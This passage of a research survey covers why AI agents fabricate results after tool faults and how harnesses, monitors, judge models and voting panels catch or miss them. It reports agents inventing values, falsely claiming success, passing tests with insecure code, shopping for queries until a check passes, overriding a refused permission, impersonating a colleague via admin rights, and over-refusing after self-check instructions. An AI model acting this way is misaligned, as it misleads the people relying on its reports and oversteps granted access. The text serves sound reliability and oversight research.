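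The experiment ran each combination three times, producing 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in all. A separate language model compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Two other models graded a sample of the runs and agreed on 94% of them, but they agreed on only 67% when sorting the runs by behavior, such as retry loops or drifting from the task.

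The last column below gives the assumption coverage, with honest failure as the promised failure mode.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 49% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 68% |

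Coverage for all four models is far below the 99% or more that fail-silent designs usually need. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, and it had the lowest coverage of the four. An accounting program that used whatever Haiku returned would receive a wrong total in about half of Haiku's failures. Coverage here describes fail-silent behavior, because runs that ended without any answer also count as honest failures. The share of failures that the agents announced must be somewhat lower. None of the four was a leading model by late 2026, and the two Llama models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer agents.

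The kind of fault made a large difference to how the agents failed.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Missing login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
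| File not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In Kaynar and colleagues' tests of four models, partial data was the worst fault for every agent. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data, against 5.5% overall. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because it explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication. That conclusion is less certain, because both shares are small (6.1% for the fault and 3.8% for the model) and the ratio depends on which four models they chose.

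The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger, because it includes runs in which the agents received undamaged data. The fault fired in 307 of the 324 partial-data runs, and in 84 of those it changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row. The agents therefore received damaged data in 223 runs. If they fabricated in about one in ten of the other runs, as they did with most faults, they fabricated in about half of the 223.

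Agents rarely succeeded after a refused permission partly because the test stopped them from changing a file's permissions themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this restriction, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama's rose only from zero to 4.2%. In a company, someone may have refused the permission deliberately, in which case an agent that changed it would break an access rule.

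### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism behind the partial-data result silent ingestion. The agent accepts damaged data as valid on arrival, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. In the revenue example, the agent correctly added up half the rows, so its answer contained no sign of the problem.

Pressure from repeated failures does not seem to explain why agents invent answers. On permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%. However, a partial-data call never visibly fails, so the low-retry group includes all the partial-data runs by definition, which weakens the comparison.

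A separate experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives better evidence because it kept the task and the affected call the same and varied only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was partial, in about 20% when it was valid but empty, and in 16.0% when it was an explicit notice that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the explicit notice. The smaller Llama's rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message helps only if the model uses it.

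In 554 of 609 runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating it more often would have revealed little, because the same call returned damaged data every time. To detect the damage, the agent would have needed something to compare the reply with, such as a separate count of the rows, just as the payment service needs a checksum over the whole file.

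Four variations on the experiment show what does and doesn't reduce fabrication:

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated on partial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 28.9% | 52% |
| Instruction not to invent data | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% | 40% |
| Monitor without its final model check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 41% |
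| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32% |

The standard agents write out their reasoning before each action. Without this step, they were right just as often but fabricated more, and the extra fabrications almost entirely replaced honest failures. Writing out the reasoning seems to have helped the agents stop, because an agent that has written "this result looks incomplete" is less likely to go on and use the result.

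One instruction told agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. It cut fabrication after a refused permission from 15% to 6% but did not help when the data was partial. An agent that treats half a table as the whole table has still obtained its values from a tool, so it is following the instruction.

The monitor combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. After an error appeared, the model reviewed each further step and could send the agent up to five corrections per run. Before the agent's final answer was released, the code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool output and recomputed simple totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. The model then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. In an early version, the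 model simply judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The full monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers by almost 11 points, though with Claude Haiku correct answers fell by 5.7 points while fabrication fell by 6.9. It helped least with partial data, where it never intervened in 224 of 324 runs because it activated only after an error message. The code checks also pass an answer based on half a table, since they compare it with the same half, much as two payment programs produce matching results when they read the same bad memory cell. The monitor's instructions also listed remedies for the kinds of fault injected in the experiment, so it may do less well with faults that its designers did not foresee.

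### Errors that turn into stories

The agents in that experiment stopped after at most 20 steps. Wu studied failures that lasted for days in the personal assistant that invented a crisis at Hugging Face. That system had a real user, ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, and had 4,286 automated tests. Wu analysed all 22 completed cases between April 9 and June 2, 2026 in which the system had been failing while all its automatic indicators looked normal.

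Four of these count as fail-plausible, although in the case of the weekly review a script produced the false text, not a model. Besides the Hugging Face digest, a model was responsible for two:

- A monitoring program posted an alert that stayed in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question. The model replied that it had received the follow-up task from the alert, and told the user to give a system program access to the whole disk.
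- A job that writes an evening digest received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project. The model inferred that the project must have been released, announced a version number that existed only in an internal change log, and made up a source.

Wu argues that the models were continuing a text coherently, as they were trained to do, and that the fault lay in the software that mixed error messages, old alerts and unlabelled background into their input. In the Hugging Face case, the most important repair was a single change that kept diagnostic messages out of the data by sending them to a separate error channel. The argument is convincing for these incidents but does not explain every failure. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated in 16% of runs even after an explicit message that the data were unavailable.

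The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file whose name the harness reserved for control instructions. Anything in that file made the model answer every message with a fixed acknowledgement, which the messaging software removed before delivery. The user received no replies, although every component was working as designed.

In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to it. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations. The diagnostic programs ran under the same restriction and returned empty results, which were recorded as normal during the diagnosis. Ordinary software made the same mistake that agents make with partial data, because it could not distinguish finding nothing from being denied access.

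A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures, often from a vague impression that a digest was shallow or had not arrived. Automated tests discovered almost none, because failures caught by tests never entered the collection. Wu also examined whether the system's own audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It could not have caught 13 of them and could have partly caught the other two. In 12 cases the audit had no check of the relevant kind. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

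The study covers only one system over eight weeks, and nobody independent classified the incidents. The operator sorted them with Claude, which had helped build the system and also drafted the paper. Because Wu collected only silent failures, the study can't show what share of all failures were silent. It also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by June, which probably include those that stayed silent longest. The study does show that errors can turn into believable stories in ordinary use, and that a system can pass a large set of tests while producing wrong output for weeks.

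Agents also deliver plausible wrong results when no tool has failed. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent programs write or repair security-sensitive Python code. In 170 of 1,030 runs, about one in six, the code passed the available tests but was still insecure. One agent had to repair a program that ran a system command built from a user's input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Some of the agent programs used a second agent to review the code, but in the confirmed cases this review did not stop the insecure version. All seven ran on the same small and now old model, GPT-4o-mini, which may be why they produced similar insecure code.

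### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to the two stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to match the patterns in a huge body of text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would match the text very badly, so training moves the model away from that answer. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. A model that matches the text well still produces a date in the right form for a birthday it has not learned.

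Their proof uses the model as a judge of statements. Suppose we test it on a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. If there are E possible falsehoods, we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model will therefore generate each falsehood it accepts with a probability above 1/E. In the test mixture the same falsehood has a weight of only 1/(2E), because the falsehoods share half of the mixture. So accepted falsehoods add at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its rate of misjudgement. Rejected truths have a similar effect, because the probability that the model withholds from them has to go somewhere, and nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. The result is

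rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgement − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

For example, a model with no information about birthdays gives all 365 dates the same probability. It accepts none of them, so it misjudges the true half of the mixture. There are 364 false dates for each true one and δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a randomly chosen date is wrong. The same method also bounds the error on partly learned facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays, because the share of facts seen only once indicates how many the text leaves out.

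The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four more right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for falsehoods can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

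Human preferences may push in the same direction. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so the model gets more reward for sounding sure. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which suggests that training could draw on signals of uncertainty the models already have.

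This explanation fits the fabrications that followed a refused permission, where the agent had evidence that it lacked the data but still stated a value. A short instruction removed more than half of these fabrications. The explanation fits silent ingestion poorly, because an agent that has accepted a partial table as complete has no reason to admit ignorance. Better scoring could therefore reduce fabrication after visible errors without improving the partial-data cases.

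### Equal accuracy, different failures

An accuracy figure can't distinguish an agent that admits failure from one that guesses. Suppose two agents each try to work out the payment total on 100 evenings when something has gone wrong. As in the earlier example, a wrong total costs the owner 100 and a missing one costs 2.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct totals | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong totals | 10 | 35 |
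| Admissions that it has no total | 30 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong totals as a share of all failures | 25% | 88% |
| Correct minus wrong | 50 | 25 |
| Cost to the owner | 1,060 | 3,510 |

The two agents have the same accuracy, but B costs the owner more than three times as much. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek differ similarly in the experiment with broken tools. Haiku was right only five percentage points less often than DeepSeek, but at these prices 100 faulted runs would cost about 1,940 with Haiku and 600 with DeepSeek.

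The scoring rule also determines when guessing improves an agent's expected score. If only accuracy counts, guessing helps whenever the agent has any chance of being right. If each wrong answer cancels a correct one, guessing helps only when the agent is more than 50% likely to be right. Given the shop owner's costs, though, the agent should send a total only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. Scoring correct minus wrong answers is better than scoring accuracy alone, but it still rewards far more guessing than the owner would want.

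Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, reports accuracy, correct minus wrong answers, and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers. It varies widely between leading models. On October 28, 2026, it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

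A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, and that it admitted it didn't know or gave a partial answer on the remaining 17% or so. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and only 4% or 5% wrongly. Carbon therefore had the higher net score, 54 against 48, and an owner with the payment service's costs would strongly prefer it.

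A newer model may guess more or less often than the one before it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Such large differences between successive models suggest that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, and that buyers should check it again after every upgrade.

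The test measures how models respond to questions they can't answer from memory. It includes no truncated tables or failing tools, so a low rate on it is weak evidence about silent ingestion. A model that seldom guesses at facts could still add up only half the payments because the table was truncated, and send the owner that sum.

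## Making the software around an agent stop wrong results

An agent that reads a truncated table sees no error, so something else, such as the owner, a second model or a check in the harness, has to catch the incomplete total. Something must also keep that total from being sent, and experiments from 2026 show that warning the agent is often not enough.

### Agents that report work they have not done

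In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false claims of success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench by agents from eight model families. In this public benchmark, agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent fails if it announces a refund that the database doesn't show.

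The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these by the wording of the agent's last message, treating words like "successfully" as a claim of success and phrases like "I cannot" as an honest report of failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as unclear. Advani labelled a sample of 200 by hand, and 91.5% of those labels matched the ones based on wording.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
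|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system too, and so could contradict an agent that wrongly announced a repair. That may explain the 3%, but telecoms was the only such domain, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways too. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

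The share also varied between models, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In the false successes, it tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. Some end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so there is no need to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry. That figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything, and the four models date from 2023 and 2024.

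Later work suggests the problem persists. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found false claims of success in 27.4% of runs without added hazards, 39.8% with injected faults and 61.4% with several hazards combined. These are shares of all runs, including successful ones. The comparable figure for tau2-bench is about 6%, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks.

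### Asking another model, or counting words

Operators often have a second language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent finished the job. Advani tested this with five judge models and five versions of the instructions, measuring AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task.

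The judges seem to have relied on tone. Whatever the database showed, they gave much lower suspicion scores to runs with a confident closing message than to runs in which the agent admitted failure. In AppWorld, where there was no closing message, they tended to take a long series of calls as a sign of completion, and no judge scored above 0.54. Most of these judges are older models, and newer ones might do better, but a judge that reads only the conversation has no independent evidence of what the database contains.

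A much simpler program did better. It counts the words and word pairs in a record and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data and took about a millisecond per run. The labels also came from wording, so the program might only have relearned the list of phrases, but two results count against this. Hiding the 30 most predictive words barely changed the score, and a similar program scored 0.95 in AppWorld, where the labels came from the database entry and the program saw only the sequence of calls.

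Of 1,000 tau2-bench runs that look successful, about 70 are false successes. If the program flags the 100 most suspicious runs, it finds about 50 of the 70, and the other 50 it flags are real successes. That is accurate enough to help choose which runs a person should check, but not to block results automatically. Advani also reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, against the program's 72%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, so flagging 10% of runs could have found at most about a fifth of them. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

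The program also depends on vocabulary. It scored about 0.69 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a version of it scored between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of the verdicts changed for both judges and trained programs. An agent that learned to avoid certain phrases could probably escape detection. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the system, as the benchmark does.

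### Services that answer a different question

The harness can compare an agent's claim with the database when the agent was supposed to change something. If the agent just looks something up, the harness has only the service's reply, which may be wrong. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, such as databases of genes, chemicals and scientific papers.

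Ten of the services ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, with the status code for success. ChEMBL, a chemical database, reported 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225. A person might notice an error that large. iNaturalist, a site for wildlife observations, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, and either number looks plausible. Six of 14 services sent fewer records per page than requested without reporting an error, and three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. Altogether, 11 of the 15 services gave at least one wrong result without reporting an error. The other four rejected every mistake they received.

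### The count identity

Such a reply is well formed and doesn't contradict itself, so inspecting it more closely doesn't help. The harness can instead send related queries whose answers must fit together. For any two conditions A and B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of records the service reports. Dip and colleagues call this the count identity. Suppose 120 records meet condition A. Of these, 30 also meet B and 90 do not. The agent asks how many records meet both, and the harness adds the other two queries.

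| Query | Working service | Service that ignores B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 120 |
| A and not B | 90 | 120 |
| Sum of these two | 120 | 240 |
| A alone | 120 | 120 |

The broken service's counts for the two parts add up to 240 records, but its count for the whole is 120, so at least one of its answers is wrong. The harness can detect this without the correct count. It repeats the test for each condition in the query, so three conditions take up to six extra queries.

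The identity can't reveal an error that affects all the queries in the same way. Suppose B requires the tissue to be "lung", but the service also accepts any value that begins with "lung", so 35 records match instead of 30. The service reports 35 and 85, which still add up to 120. If the same half of the rows were missing from every query, the counts might be 15, 45 and 60, which also fit. The identity would therefore not have exposed the truncated revenue table described earlier. To catch that error, the harness would need a row count from another source.

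The identity can also raise a false alarm. If 10 of the 120 records have no value for B, many databases count them neither as B nor as not B, and the parts add up to only 110. A false alarm can also occur if the total changes between queries.

### Exact and learned checks

The count identity is an exact check because any service that applies its filters correctly must pass it. Dip and colleagues use several others. Every record in a returned list must meet the filter, and none may appear twice. If the service publishes the parameters it accepts, the harness can reject a request that uses any other. The harness can also change a filter's value and repeat the query, because an unchanged count suggests that the service ignored the filter. This last check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. Of 84 operations documented by 13 public services, 61 allowed at least one exact check apart from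 the parameter list, but most lookups of a single record allowed none.

A learned check is a rule that a program extracts from earlier correct replies, such as that prices are positive or that an end date follows a start date. It can raise a false alarm on a correct but unusual reply. If a rule has held in *n* correct examples, Dip and colleagues estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), which is 10% after 8 examples and 1% after 98.

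Their harness, SilentGuard, uses this estimate to choose a response:

1. It checks every tool result and passes on those that satisfy all the checks.
2. If a result fails, it sends the same request again and passes on the new result only if that one succeeds.
3. If the second result also fails, and the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the harness removes the value. It tells the agent that it could not verify the value and which other tools might help.
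4. If the failed check is less certain, the harness leaves the value in place and adds a warning.
5. If the agent then answers with a count that never passed a check, the harness rejects the answer, at most twice, and after that reports that the count cannot be determined.

None of the learned checks had enough examples to reach 1%. In practice SilentGuard withheld values after exact checks and warned after learned ones.

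### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues then tested what an agent does with a failed check. They asked seven open-weight models how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the runs with faults, the catalogue returned wrong counts in one of six ways, and repeating a request gave the same wrong count.

| What the harness does | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there is no fault |
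|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent and says it may decline to answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone made little difference, although the agents noticed it. After a warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem, but most agents still reported the number. Also telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from zero to 59% depending on the model. The same permission without a check left 73.3% of answers wrong, since the agents had no reason to use it. Similarly, Kaynar and colleagues found that an instruction not to invent data didn't help with partial tables.

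Another experiment tested evidence and enforcement separately. A judge model reviewed each count with or without the results of the harness's extra queries. Its verdict either went to the agent as advice or made the harness block the count.

| | Judge advises the agent | Harness blocks on the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the extra queries | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| Judge sees the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

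Blocking did not help without evidence, because the judge had no basis for picking out the wrong counts. Evidence helped little when the judge could only advise the agent. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, but the agent still reported the number in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

Removing the failed count also matters. When the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count, even though it answered a different question.

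Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, newer and stronger than the open models, also failed without a guard, and the strongest, Sol, was wrong most often (89.4%). A warning cut Sol's wrong answers to 11.3% but raised those of another version, Luna, from 59.0% to 63.2%. When the harness withheld the count, each of the three was wrong in at most 1.4% of runs. Telling the three models to run the check themselves cut their wrong answers to 4.5% on average, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused most of those tasks.

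An operator who relies on warnings would therefore have to retest them after every change of model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends permissions and independent gates that the agent cannot waive. It also counts abstaining when evidence is incomplete as reliable behavior.

### The price in unanswered tasks

SilentGuard rarely finds the right answer when a service is broken, and correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of that drop probably comes from faults in which the service ignored the word "not". In those cases the agent's own count was usually right, but the harness's extra queries gave wrong results, so the check failed.

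Researchers compare cautious and less cautious systems by their risk, the share of answers that are wrong, and their coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer. Dip and colleagues calculated both for a mixture of tasks in which a quarter meet a fault. Without a guard, the agents answered 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers were wrong. With SilentGuard, they answered 67%, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. The last column of the table uses the shop owner's costs from earlier, 100 for a wrong result and 2 for a missing one.

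| Per 100 tasks | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 68 | 22 | 10 | 2,220 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 | 266 |

The guard prevents 20 wrong answers but loses three correct ones, so it would be worth using even if a wrong answer were only slightly worse than a missing one. In most real uses, faults are probably much rarer than one task in four, so the benefit would be smaller, but the guard did not reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks.

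The 1.7% applies to faults that the count identity can detect. After finishing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six more types of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness without any model. The harness withheld 79 wrong counts and 43 correct ones, so wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5% of tasks, while correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 wrong counts that it released had passed the check. In most of these, the service matched words with the same stem instead of the exact value, an error much like the "lung" example.

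They also tried having the harness repair a failed count by computing it another way. On the new faults this produced 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and the harness marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. Like PostgreSQL's second attempt to flush data, the repair turned detected errors back into silent ones. Sending every request twice helps if a fault lasts only one or two calls. In another benchmark, agents completed 60.4% of tasks that way when the fault was brief, compared with 47.6% under SilentGuard. But it didn't help with lasting faults, and it duplicated bookings, payments and messages.

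The best results came from stopping the bad request before it reached the service. On nine real services, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. Unguarded agents were wrong 89.8% of the time. When the harness rejected any parameter that the service doesn't publish, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. An agent that gets an immediate error can correct its request, often from the list of allowed parameters in the error, while one that learns only that a count is unreliable usually has to give up. The services could do the same without a harness by rejecting unknown parameters, which is fail-fast behavior in Gray's sense.

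### Several agents and a vote

Many tasks, such as summarising a contract, have no identity to test. A designer might then run the agent several times and take the majority answer, as with redundant payment machines. This works to the extent that the runs fail independently.

The same agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on another. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, never on 28, and sometimes on the other 45, for an average success rate of 68%. Voting among these runs could not have solved the 28 tasks where every run failed, which account for nearly 60% of all failed runs. Always picking a successful run where one existed would have solved 122 tasks, or 81%.

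On the tasks in between, a vote helps only if the agent is usually right. If an agent is right 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. *DIANOIA* (2026) measured this effect on hard competition mathematics, where voting over samples from one model cut accuracy from 70.0% to 56.7%. On two tests of writing code and calling functions, voting added only 2.0 and 0.5 points, partly because correct programs can differ in form, which splits the vote. Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment on school mathematics in which voting raised accuracy by 17.9 points.

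In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured the correlation between votes, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking the same model three times gained almost nothing. Votes by open-weight models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6.

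Their model of voting shows why a larger committee doesn't solve this. Each vote depends on a score with two parts, one that all members share and one that is private to each member. As the committee grows, the private parts average out but the shared part stays. The error rate of a majority vote therefore never falls below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where *p* is the accuracy of one member, ρ is the correlation between the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *p* is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, the fraction is 0.84/0.77, or 1.09, and the limit is about 14%. One member alone is wrong 20% of the time. Three members that failed independently would be wrong 10.4% of the time, which is better than an unlimited number of members with this correlation.

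Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Coding agents also tend to fail together. When Ron and colleagues used them to repeat Knight and Leveson's test of independently written programs, 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt or the programming language had little effect on how much failures overlapped, while changing the model had more.

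A panel's effective number of votes expresses this overlap in one figure. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on one set of questions, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others.

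Other panels have had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 votes but still outperformed every individual judge. A panel is most useful when nobody can tell in advance which member is best, or when several members are about equally good and make somewhat different mistakes.

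*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that of the part that combines their answers. It suggests passing disagreements to a human reviewer.

A designer can also choose how many agents must agree based on the loss from each kind of mistake. The shop's owner loses 50 times as much from a wrong total as from a missing one, so the service could send a total only when every agent agrees. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of required votes this way cut the average loss on their scale from 60.25 with a simple majority to 52.50. Also accounting for the measured correlations cut it only a little further, to 50.77.

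Disagreement is therefore a good reason to stop, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On questions as hard as Kohli's, even a unanimous panel of nine would fall short of the 98% accuracy that the owner's costs require.

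## Restarting or handing over after an agent stops

When a harness withholds a doubtful count, a person or another program has to pick up the unfinished task. That is safe only if the agent stopped in time, stopped visibly and left its saved state intact, as Schneider's definition of fail-stop requires. An agent can violate all three conditions in a single run.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run from a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns of the run, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

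Everyone could see the renamed account before anything stopped. The agent never halted. Its reports of waiting looked like those of an agent waiting for a slow colleague, much as a stuck program can keep sending heartbeats. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

### Evidence that no agent acted on

To find out where such failures start, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents share a task, mostly answering questions or writing code. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and traced the failure to its earliest cause. In the median run, the error occurred less than a fifth of the way through.

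| In the 95 failed runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| The record contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent mentioned the evidence and carried on | 19 |
| An agent received the evidence and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 (31%) |
| An agent attempted a repair, usually a new plan or a retry | 34 |
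| The repair removed the whole error | 0 |

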